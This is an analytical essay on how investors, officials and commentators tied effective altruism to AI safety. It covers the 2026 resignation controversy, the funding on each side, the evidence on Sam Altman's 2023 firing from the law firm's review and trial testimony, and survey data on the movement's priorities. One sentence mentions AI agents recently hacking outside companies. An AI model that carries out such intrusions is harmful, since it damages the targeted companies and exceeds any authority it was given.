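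The hosts of *All-In* spent much of their next episode on the affair and presented the alarm as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, they suggested it was a "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the coming elections and to the threat that open-source AI posed to the leading companies. A few days later, Sacks suggested that the resignation itself had been "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

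The part of the charge about open-source AI gives the companies a plausible motive, since free models take their customers and strict rules might hold those models back. But Coxon had attacked the companies that were supposed to gain. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it a bad time for a researcher to announce that the company was endangering everyone and for its own staff to agree. The date of the election explains little, because almost any alarm about AI in 2026 would have come within months of it. AI agents had also recently hacked outside companies, which was a simpler reason for people to be alarmed.

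### Goertzel's "media-hacking playbook"

Ben Goertzel tried to supply the evidence that the podcast lacked. In an essay of 15 September, which grew out of research by his son Zar, he traced Coxon's past and concluded that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had made up his mind before entering the industry and then waited for a chosen time to speak.

Goertzel found that Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", in 2021, before working on any leading language model. The college had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Coxon $20,159 through a scholarship programme in 2022, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel conceded that the exact figure was "online gossip at this point", because records of individual recipients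 no longer seemed to be public.

He then connected this history to the published advice of 80,000 Hours, which had long encouraged people worried about AI to take jobs at the leading companies and change them from within. Goertzel admitted that this "isn't a stupid idea". He also noted that Coxon intended to become a public advocate, since Coxon had told Time magazine he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of dangerous AI.

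If the scholarship record is right, Coxon probably had ties to effective altruist funders and an interest in the long-term future before he joined OpenAI. This corrects the story of a programmer who took a fresh look at his work one day and panicked. Readers were entitled to know about this background when judging how independent his testimony was.

The findings are much weaker as evidence that anyone staged the resignation. Many effective altruists work at the leading AI companies, and the people who fear the technology most are the most likely to resign over it. A sincere resignation is therefore quite likely to come from someone with an old grant or fellowship. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of people who resign sincerely have such a tie, as do 90 per cent of those who stage a resignation. Discovering the tie should then raise a 10 per cent suspicion that a resignation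 was staged to only about 14 per cent. Messages agreeing on a date, a draft written by somebody else or a payment for resigning would be much stronger evidence, and Goertzel produced none of these.

Coxon's short stay at Anthropic is the most suggestive detail. He joined only that summer, and accounts of how long he lasted range from six weeks to four months. He might have taken the job so that he could quit publicly. He might equally have moved from OpenAI because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety, and then been disappointed. According to the press accounts that Goertzel summarized, Coxon left two months before his shares in the company vested (became his to keep). Someone motivated by money would have waited, so his early departure is good evidence that he meant what he said. It is poor evidence that he planned it alone, because a committed activist might also have given up the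 shares.

The word "orchestrated" can describe both planned publicity and deception. Coxon may well have timed his announcement for effect, and friends may have helped spread it, as people do for most causes. That would be consistent with Goertzel's own admission that Coxon's fear seemed sincere, but the "psyop" theory suggests something closer to deliberate deception.

### The attack moves into government

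On Monday 14 September 2026, six days after the resignation, Trump attacked the AI safety movement in a series of posts. Later that day he called Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was being interviewed live at the *All-In* podcast's summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told an audience of technology executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax."

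None of the remarks Basu quoted from that day mentions effective altruism. Trump denied the danger, blamed Democrats for the panic, compared it to the investigation of his ties to Russia, and asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies.

Pentagon officials have named the movement. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that a Pentagon post on X read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a former Uber executive and now the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". According to Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, defence secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to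 "strong arm the United States military into submission".

Hegseth's complaint was about who decides how the military uses AI, and someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could share it. Michael's was about where the safety movement's ideas come from. Neither supports Trump's claim of a hoax, because the people behind a hoax know the story is false, and the officials described people who believed it too strongly.

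The following week, a memo circulated in the White House that tied these complaints to Amodei. It was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who built the network. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) also quoted the adviser's claim that the movement puts "shrimp over families". Effective altruists do write about the welfare of shrimp, and most of those who answered a 2024 survey leaned left, so the movement was easy for Republicans to attack.

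The memo was least accurate about Amodei, who has denied being a member of the movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology". Amodei has advised Open Philanthropy in the past, and Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky. These ties would matter if Open Philanthropy were judging Anthropic's conduct, but they do not make Amodei one of the movement's founders.

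Hostility to the movement extended beyond Trump's allies. A Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and that what they say about AI safety was "bullshit".

### Who held office and who had money at stake

Casado and Tan spoke in 2024 as investors, and neither held public office. Goertzel wrote as a founder of AI companies and had an interest in whether governments would let such companies continue. Huang sells the chips that AI developers need. Trump, Hegseth and Michael spoke as officials.

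Sacks held government office and had a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, when he accused Anthropic in October 2025 and described the "Doomer Industrial Complex" that November. By September 2026 he was no longer Trump's AI adviser but co-chaired the president's science council. Basu (2026) reported in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Andreessen and David Friedberg, another *All-In* host, sat on the same council. Chamath Palihapitiya, a third host, held no AI post at the time, but people in Washington were mentioning him as a possible next AI adviser.

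These men had considerable influence over policy. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of Sacks, says he wrote the executive order that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and that he was instrumental in a deal to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China. In 2026 the White House considered a 90-day government review of the most capable models before their release. According to Basu, Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was too long.

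Sacks had investments of his own, so he was in a weak position to treat other people's funding as proof of bad faith. Those investments don't make his arguments wrong, just as a grant didn't make Coxon's wrong.

### What the money shows

The sums on each side are public enough to compare, though they paid for different things.

| Amount | Who paid or organised it | What it was for | Reported by |
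|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion | Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, in total | Studying or reducing existential risk from AI | Roytburg |
| $30 million | Open Philanthropy, from 2017 | A grant to OpenAI | Scribner |
| Nearly $10 million | Open Philanthropy, by the time of SB 1047 | The Center for AI Safety | Ball |
| $20,159 | Good Ventures, in 2022 | Coxon's scholarship | Goertzel |
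| More than $100 million | A political operation that Sacks endorsed, for the 2026 midterms | Promoting Trump's AI agenda and punishing candidates who want tougher rules | Basu |

The effective altruist donors' billion dollars covers many years and pays for research as well as advocacy, while the $100 million budget of one political operation on the industry's side was for a single round of elections. A fairer comparison is between that budget and one year of the movement's funding for AI safety. By the estimates that Karen Hao cites for 2021 and 2022, the two were about equal, even with laboratory work included in the movement's total.

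The $30 million grant is weak evidence of a secret campaign against AI companies, because Open Philanthropy disclosed it and the recipient, OpenAI, is an AI company.

It is also unclear how far effective altruists control the money that critics attribute to them. In March 2025 Ozzie Gooen, a member of the movement, wrote in *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes* (Gooen, 2020), his running page of short posts, that Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) paid for the large majority of effective altruist activity. He thought the foundation's leaders did not claim to be especially committed to the movement and would mostly deny having to answer to it. If Gooen is right, Weiss-Blatt's phrase "top down" fits the power of one donor better than a plot by a movement.

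Money could corrupt the debate without anyone lying. Donors choose which researchers can afford to work full time, and those researchers write the reports that legislators read. People who doubt that AI is dangerous may find no comparable foundation to fund them, although in 2024 plenty of companies and investors were willing to argue their side. The sensible remedy is for experts on both sides to disclose who pays them. Lovely pointed out that when Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, attacked SB 1047 in a Fortune op-ed, she did not mention that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her startup.

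None of this shows that the grant recipients were pretending to fear AI. Even Casado, who resented the funding, thought the fear predated ChatGPT and the technology behind it. Donors like Moskovitz mostly paid people who were already worried about AI to work on the problem, which drew more attention to their concerns.

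## Did effective altruism cause Sam Altman's firing?

The investors and founders who blamed effective altruism in November 2023 were guessing at the directors' motives. That guess made their early criticism much more persuasive, because the firing seemed to show what effective altruists do once they have power. Since then, the directors have given their accounts, a law firm has investigated the firing, and the main participants have testified under oath.

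### What outsiders knew that weekend

When Khosla and Armstrong commented, the public knew that two of the four directors who removed Altman had ties to effective altruism. The board's only published explanation was one sentence accusing him of a lack of candour. Sutskever told employees that the firing was needed to make sure AGI benefits everyone, which suggested a dispute over safety. Platformer collected other hints of such a dispute. Altman was reportedly seeking billions of dollars for a new company to make AI chips, which might have sped up AI development. OpenAI had also just announced custom chatbots, an early step towards AI agents, and their release had reportedly infuriated Sutskever.

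The guess that effective altruism caused the firing was therefore reasonable, but some critics were too sure of it. Khosla's op-ed appeared under a line blaming "misplaced concern about existential risk", which went well beyond Sutskever's reported remark. Armstrong was more careful and used "if" to make his claim conditional.

### Shear's denial and the fear of a label

Emmett Shear, whom the directors chose as interim chief executive on the Sunday, wrote that evening that they had not fired Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety". Shear had taken no part in the decision, so his account was secondhand, and he badly needed the staff to stay. His wording also did not exclude a more general worry about safety. Brad Lightcap had ruled out safety as the reason a day earlier, but he was an executive trying to steady the company and had no seat on the board.

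The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI's leaders and employees had worried about the press portraying them as "a bunch of effective altruists", in the words of one of them. They discussed the problem in a Slack channel that included Sutskever on 15 November, two days before the firing. One senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the Journal explained as putting more distance between OpenAI and the movement. The newspaper did not name the people it quoted.

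Executives and staff at OpenAI were already complaining about effective altruism, and anyone who wanted distance from the movement had a reason to want Toner off the board. The movement's bad reputation may therefore have helped cause the confrontation, which is different from Khosla's claim that the directors acted on its beliefs.

Toner gave her first interview about the firing in December, which Robison (2023) summarized in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. She said the decision was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, but declined to discuss details. She had already written on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She had reason to say this whether or not it was true, because much of the industry was blaming her and she intended to keep working on AI policy.

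### The law firm's review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The lawyers also ruled out concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. They attributed the firing to a breakdown in the previous board's relationship with Altman and a loss of trust in him.

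They concluded that the board's one-sentence explanation was accurate and that the directors had the right to fire Altman, though his conduct did not require it. They also found that the directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to their concerns. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", OODA Loop (2024) reported.

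OpenAI published only a summary of the report. Taylor and Larry Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and the board declared its full confidence in him when it announced the findings. A finding that he had neglected safety would have embarrassed the company, so the new directors had a motive to describe the firing as the result of a personal falling-out. But the summary also contains no evidence that an outside ideology drove the firing, even though such evidence would have helped Altman and the new directors had no similar motive to protect Toner and McCauley.

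Shivon Zilis, who left the board earlier in 2023, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and complained that the law firm had not told the public what really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, The Verge, 2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness either, since she has four children with Musk.

### What the former directors said in 2024

Toner and McCauley responded to the review in a joint statement. They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

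In May 2024 Toner gave examples on a podcast. She said, for instance, that after she co-published a paper that angered Altman, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that the directors were by then "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". By her account, the quarrel over the paper deepened their existing distrust of him.

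Earlier reporting fits this. In December 2023, unnamed people familiar with the discussions told Time that Altman had falsely told one director that another wanted Toner removed immediately. They said the episode was one of several and had not prompted the firing by itself. Someone familiar with Altman's side told The New Yorker that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board.

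Replying to Toner and McCauley in The Economist, Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. This did not contradict Toner's account, because she had accused Altman of dishonesty. The directors who fired Altman and those who replaced them disagreed about whether he should run the company, but neither group said he had lost his job over a dispute about safety.

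Their agreement doesn't rule out that safety concerned some of the people involved. When Mira Murati left the company in September 2024, Fortune (2024) recalled that Sutskever had raised alarms about Altman paying too little attention to the risks of AI. The same article cited a New York Times report that the board had relied partly on Murati's criticism of Altman.

### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

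Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose, and his lawyers spent a lot of time on the firing because it bore on Altman's honesty, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyers asked about the directors' haste and links to Anthropic, a competitor. The witnesses therefore faced hostile questions from one side or the other and risked prosecution if they lied.

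Sutskever gave the most detailed account in a deposition on 1 October 2025, part of which a reader posted on the forum LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

Sutskever took his concerns to Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. One or all of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him for supporting screenshots, most or all of which came from Murati. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, alleging on its first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. He thought Altman should be fired.

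OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, and he said he had only "vague knowledge of that". Sutskever began the process that led to Altman's firing. If the directors had acted for the sake of effective altruism, he would probably have known more about Toner's connection to the movement's largest funder. He was also not a firm ally of Toner's, since he had at one point supported removing her or asking her to leave.

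Sutskever had reason to be careful about harming OpenAI, because he still owned a stake that had gained value since he left and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he had also founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence. His account is more believable because much of it was embarrassing to him, including that he had not checked Murati's information with the other people involved. In court on 11 May 2026, he confirmed that he had written the memo. He had later supported Altman's return to try to save the company, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

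Toner and McCauley testified in recorded videos. Toner said that Sutskever's approach was a starting point for the decision, and that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Robertson and colleagues reported that she had learned about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and a "toxic culture" where others copied his dishonesty, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Both women had lost their board seats because of the decision they were defending. But Sutskever had made the same complaint in his memo before the firing, so they can't have invented it afterwards to excuse themselves.

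Murati's testimony is especially useful because she criticized both sides. Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered, "Not always." She also said he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Yet she had wanted Altman back, and she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She now runs a competing AI company, but she had already described her frustrations with his management in a 2022 document (Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

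Altman denied trying to deceive the directors. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he told the court that he and the board had stopped trusting each other and had disagreed strongly, and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He didn't blame effective altruism in these answers.

### What the verdict decided

The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 after about two hours of deliberation. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury decided Musk had sued after the three-year time limit, so it did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. According to Fortune, she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. Musk said he would appeal.

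The verdict doesn't prove that Altman was honest or that the directors had a hidden motive. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled either question. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that Musk accused the defendants of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. A jury could have decided both claims without considering why four directors voted to remove Altman. The lawsuit is useful on this question for its testimony.

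### Toner's paper and the talks with Anthropic

Critics of effective altruism now have better evidence than they had in 2023. In October of that year, Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. They wrote that this avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. An OpenAI director was publicly praising a competitor for being more cautious than her own company. Sutskever thought her article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member.

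The paper is good evidence of what Toner valued but weaker evidence of why she voted to fire Altman, since by her account the directors already distrusted him. According to the Journal, she told the board that she had not expected the paper to reach a wide audience and wished she had phrased things better.

Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, most likely on the Saturday, the directors discussed a proposal to merge with Anthropic, which would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever recalled Anthropic expressing "excitement" at first. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks soon ended because of practical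 obstacles that Anthropic raised.

In a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner wrote that she "wasn't the one" who had arranged the call and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection of the other directors' support. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the talks had taken place, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported. He did not know which side had made the first approach.

OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about connections that would make the merger talks look suspicious, from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to Holden Karnofsky, and to Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei. On this reading, directors with ties to effective altruism removed Altman and then tried to hand his company to people they knew through the movement. A merger would also have left one fewer competitor in the race to build AGI, which someone worried about that race might welcome.

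But the directors made Murati interim chief executive on Friday and chose Shear on Sunday, which suggests they were improvising more than following a plan to put Anthropic in charge. By the weekend they also had an ordinary reason to look for a partner, because their executives were warning that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. Anthropic was one of very few companies that could have taken it over, and was run by former OpenAI staff.

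Sutskever's memo is especially hard to reconcile with the idea of an Anthropic plot. In it he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands Dario Amodei had made while still at OpenAI, including demands to run all of its research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he thought Altman should have refused outright. The talks are reasonable evidence that some directors trusted Anthropic's leaders, but they don't show that the directors fired Altman for Anthropic's benefit.

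### Did it cause the firing?

The four directors who removed Altman needed every vote, so Sutskever's and D'Angelo's were as necessary as those of the two effective altruists, Toner and McCauley. To show that effective altruism caused the firing, critics would need a reason to think that directors with the same information but no ties to the movement would have kept Altman. Sutskever, who proposed the firing, had no documented ties to the movement. D'Angelo's supposed ties are weak, and he probably asked for the evidence.

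Zilis had a similar complaint while she was a director. She testified that she and the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling them. Her closeness to Musk gave her a reason to criticize Altman in court, though after the firing she had sent Altman a kind message and told him she had no idea what was going on.

The claim that effective altruism caused the firing is poorly supported. There was motive and opportunity, but the memo, the law firm's findings and the sworn testimony all give another reason. The best argument for the claim is that a board with more business people would never have acted. Sutskever evidently thought something like that, since he waited for the board to change. But he was waiting for directors who were less friendly to Altman, and a director can be independent of a chief executive without being an effective altruist.

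### Did it shape the directors' judgement?

The law firm distinguished distrust of Altman from concern about safety, but the two were hard to separate at OpenAI. The directors might one day have had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, and they would have depended on the chief executive to tell them the truth about it. Murati's account of the skipped safety review concerns both honesty and safety, and Sutskever's memo included a section on the same kind of incident. He later admitted he had known about it only second-hand and didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review.

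McCauley said in her deposition that the directors doubted they had meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who expects AI to become extremely dangerous will be less willing to tolerate a chief executive who hides things. Toner's and McCauley's years in effective altruist organisations probably strengthened that expectation, although neither has said so.

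Other influences also pushed the directors toward firing Altman. OpenAI's charter required every director to put the mission first, and Sutskever worried about dangerous AI without belonging to the effective altruism movement. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, based his testimony on the ordinary duties of a nonprofit board. He said that directors should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and misleads people about whether it needed one, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume that those things had happened, but his argument doesn't depend on effective altruist beliefs. The movement probably affected how seriously two of the directors took Altman's conduct, but nobody can say whether it changed their votes.

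### Does it explain how badly they did it?

Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". This partly supports Khosla, who had doubted that Toner was qualified to judge the company. But Sutskever made some of the worst mistakes himself. His memo suggested that the directors speak to certain colleagues, but he never discussed following this up with them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to several people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him. He also expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the firing, but almost all of them threatened to quit.

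Sutskever also had specific reasons for secrecy. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions about his conduct] disappear", and he sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. According to Time's sources, the directors also expected more support from OpenAI's executives because senior leaders had come to them with complaints. All of this could happen on a board with no connection to effective altruism.

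The best evidence on the other side is Toner's remark that the destruction of OpenAI would be consistent with its mission. She was answering executives who had told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. The staff letter had attributed the remark to the board, and Sutskever confirmed under oath that Toner had made it, perhaps even more bluntly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought the answer that week was "definitely 'No'".

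Toner gave a related defence in the December interview, according to Robison's summary. She said a company lawyer had told her she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once, because the firing might bring the company down. She called this an "intimidation tactic" and insisted that even OpenAI's destruction might fit its mission. Her argument was defensible as a point about a nonprofit director's duties, but disastrous as an answer to frightened executives. It may have come more easily to somebody used to weighing a company's interests against humanity's.

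Toner's remark may help explain why the directors held out for four days. It can't explain why they fired Altman so hastily and secretly, because she made it afterwards, and the law firm found that the directors had not expected the firing to endanger the company.

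## How the critics joined effective altruism to AI safety, and whether the two are the same

Many critics made or assumed the larger claim that effective altruism and AI safety are the same thing. Evidence about the firing can't settle that claim. If it is true, discrediting the movement also discredits its warnings about AI.

The table lists the statements already reported that made at least one of the four charges and named effective altruism, AI safety or both. General attacks on "AI risk", "existential risk" or "doomers" count as naming AI safety. The table includes two essays that Marc Andreessen published before the firing because they contain his fullest arguments.

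| Speaker | Date | Money or office | Charge | Named as the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | June 2023 | Invests in AI, including OpenAI | Cult | AI safety |
| Marc Andreessen | October 2023 | Same | Opposes progress | AI safety |
| Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos") | November 2023 | Co-founder of e/acc | Unfit to govern | Both |
| Brian Armstrong | November 2023 | Runs Coinbase | Unfit to govern; opposes progress | Both |
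| Vinod Khosla | November 2023 | Investor in OpenAI | Unfit to govern; opposes progress; cult | Both |
| David Sacks | November 2023 | Technology investor | Unfit to govern | Effective altruism |
| Garry Tan | 2024 | Runs Y Combinator | Opposes progress; campaign | Effective altruism |
| Anjney Midha | 2024 | Investor at Andreessen Horowitz | Campaign | AI safety |
| Martin Casado | August 2024 | Investor at Andreessen Horowitz | Campaign | Both |
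| David Sacks and Jason Calacanis | May 2025 | Sacks advised Trump on AI and had a venture firm | Cult; campaign | Effective altruism |
| David Sacks | November 2025 | Same | Campaign | Both |
| The *All-In* hosts | September 2026 | Investors, two of them on the president's science council | Campaign | AI safety |
| Ben Goertzel | September 2026 | Founder of AI companies | Cult; campaign | Effective altruism |
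| Donald Trump | September 2026 | President | Campaign | AI safety |
| Emil Michael | September 2026 | Pentagon under secretary | Cult | Both |
| Pete Hegseth | 2026 | Defence secretary | Campaign | Effective altruism |
| Author of the White House memo | September 2026 | Political adviser to Trump | Campaign | Both |

Twelve of the seventeen rows name AI safety as a whole, and seven of those also name effective altruism. The campaign charge appears in ten rows, the cult charge in five, and the other two charges in four each. The complaints about running companies all date from November 2023, and the complaints about a campaign all date from 2024 or later.

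The press recorded these statements or the speakers published them, so they are not a representative sample of opinion in Silicon Valley. Sacks had a part in four of them, and people with no complaint had little reason to post. Sorting the statements took some judgement. For example, Michael called the movement's ideas a dystopian ideology, which is close to calling the movement a cult.

### How critics made the link

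Armstrong listed the terms together in the phrase "EA, decel, AI safety coup", which Roberts quoted the day after Armstrong posted it. The phrase may just mean that one event had all three features. It could describe a single group only if the three terms applied to roughly the same people, and they don't. An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets may have no opinion about how fast AI should develop. A safety researcher at Anthropic is helping to build AI. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, wanted limits on AI mainly because of its members' jobs and voices. Verdon's post that weekend, which Lichtenberg reported, named effective altruists and doomers separately but attributed a single plan to both.

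Khosla extended his criticism of two directors to effective altruism, and then to the movement's concern about existential risk from AI. In his op-ed in The Information, he blamed the directors' "religion". The line under the headline, which an editor may have written, blamed concern about existential risk. But Khosla made the connection himself in December. According to Fortune, he complained that misinformed directors had applied the wrong religion, and he said the risk of sentient AI killing people was hardly worth discussing.

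This argument holds only if the directors acted on effective altruist beliefs, for which the evidence is poor, and if two people's conduct is typical of a movement with thousands of followers. Even if both were true, the conclusion about AI would not follow, because a movement's bad conduct is not evidence that the dangers it warns about don't exist.

In his posts that weekend, Andreessen presented the dispute as one between accelerationists and doomers, and e/acc's name implies that its opponents are effective altruists. This division is accurate only if there are no other positions. Elon Musk was hard to place in it, since Lichtenberg put him at the head of the doomers but also quoted Sacks, who was tired of doomers, as wanting Musk to receive shares in OpenAI. Vitalik Buterin offered a third position within about a week. The writer Cory Doctorow rejected both camps in Pluralistic's *The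 real AI fight*, published the week after the crisis. He called their debate "genuinely absurd" and said they agreed about something stupid.

By 2024 critics increasingly pointed to funding, tracing grants from donors such as Dustin Moskovitz to groups that wanted AI regulated. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, made the same argument in The Free Press in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026). He described effective altruism as the hidden force behind talk of AI safety and said its ideas and money ran through the institutions that build and govern AI. He thought its followers wanted to restrict the public's access to the technology.

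A grant shows that a donor wanted the work done. To show that AI safety is merely effective altruism under another name, critics would also need evidence that the money created the recipients' concern about AI, or that the concern would disappear without it. Casado, who traced the same money, thought the believers were sincere.

The funding can also support more than one account of the movement's aims. In October 2023, a month before the firing, Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) discussed a Politico investigation of billionaire-funded AI advisers in Washington. According to its headline, the network was there to create policies that favoured Silicon Valley. Sankar followed similar connections three years later and concluded that the network was keeping AI from the public. Someone who suspects regulatory capture can believe both,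 but protecting AI companies is a different aim from opposing AI.

### Where the two overlap

The critics were right that effective altruists helped build the field of AI safety. Open Philanthropy was the field's largest funder for years. According to Ball, almost every group working on AI policy after ChatGPT's release was led by people he called doomers, most of whom had come from the movement and received its funding. He named the Center for AI Safety, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for the Governance of AI. Ball opposed the safety bill those groups wanted, so he had a reason to stress their common origins.

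Admirers of the movement say something similar. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended its New York conference in October 2026, at first found the movement's turn towards AI a little off-putting, but he said that without these pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously. His remark appears in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP.

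Forlini reports that many of the movement's followers then took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could greatly benefit humanity but could also destroy it, and that many of them were drawn to safety work.

Effective altruism and AI safety are most closely connected at Anthropic. According to Scribner, Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among the company's early staff and funders. AFP describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, now works at the company. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization".

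That overstates the case. Neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, and many of Anthropic's customers and outside investors may have no interest in the movement. But Torres's prediction that a public sale of Anthropic's shares would send billions of dollars to effective altruism deserves more attention. If early employees and backers with ties to the movement grow rich and give their money away, effective altruists could become a larger source of funding for AI safety.

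Rao makes a subtler link, treating effective altruism as one part of a larger "EA formation" that also includes rationalism, longtermism, AI safety, AI governance and some of the AI industry. He thinks it's pointless to argue about who belongs, because what matters is who has absorbed the ideas and acts on them. This helps explain why people who dropped the label after FTX collapsed may still reason in the same way. It also makes his claim hard to disprove, because even a person who rejects the movement can count as evidence of its reach. Rao's term describes a shared history well, but that history doesn't mean everyone in the formation wants the same thing.

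### How many effective altruists put AI first

The movement has surveyed its followers for more than a decade. About 1,850 people answered the questions on causes in 2024. They rated each cause separately, on a scale from no resources to top priority, so one person could give several causes the highest rating.

Thirty-five per cent of respondents rated AI risks a top priority, the survey's closest measure of how many put AI first. Nearly two-thirds did not. Thirty per cent gave the same rating to global health and poverty, and 21 per cent to animal welfare. Ballan adds in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that when the two highest ratings are combined, AI risks and global health each reach around 70 per cent.

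Survey respondents also said how the movement should divide its resources. On average, they gave 36.6 per cent to helping people in the near term, 35 per cent to longtermist causes and 24.3 per cent to helping animals in the near term. The longtermist category included global catastrophic risks other than AI, so only part of that 35 per cent would go to AI.

These figures also partly support the critics. Global poverty was well ahead in the first survey, in 2015, but support for work on AI has risen steadily since the surveys first asked about it. Respondents to the *EA Survey* closest to the board crisis, about 3,000 people, rated global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens) well above other causes. In 2024 the people most involved in the movement rated AI higher than less involved respondents did. They would have spent 38.9 per cent of the movement's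 resources on longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent on helping people in the near term, whereas less involved respondents would have spent 29.7 per cent on longtermist causes and 45.8 per cent on helping people in the near term. A critic who mostly meets the movement's staff and organisers will therefore see more concern about AI than one who meets its ordinary donors.

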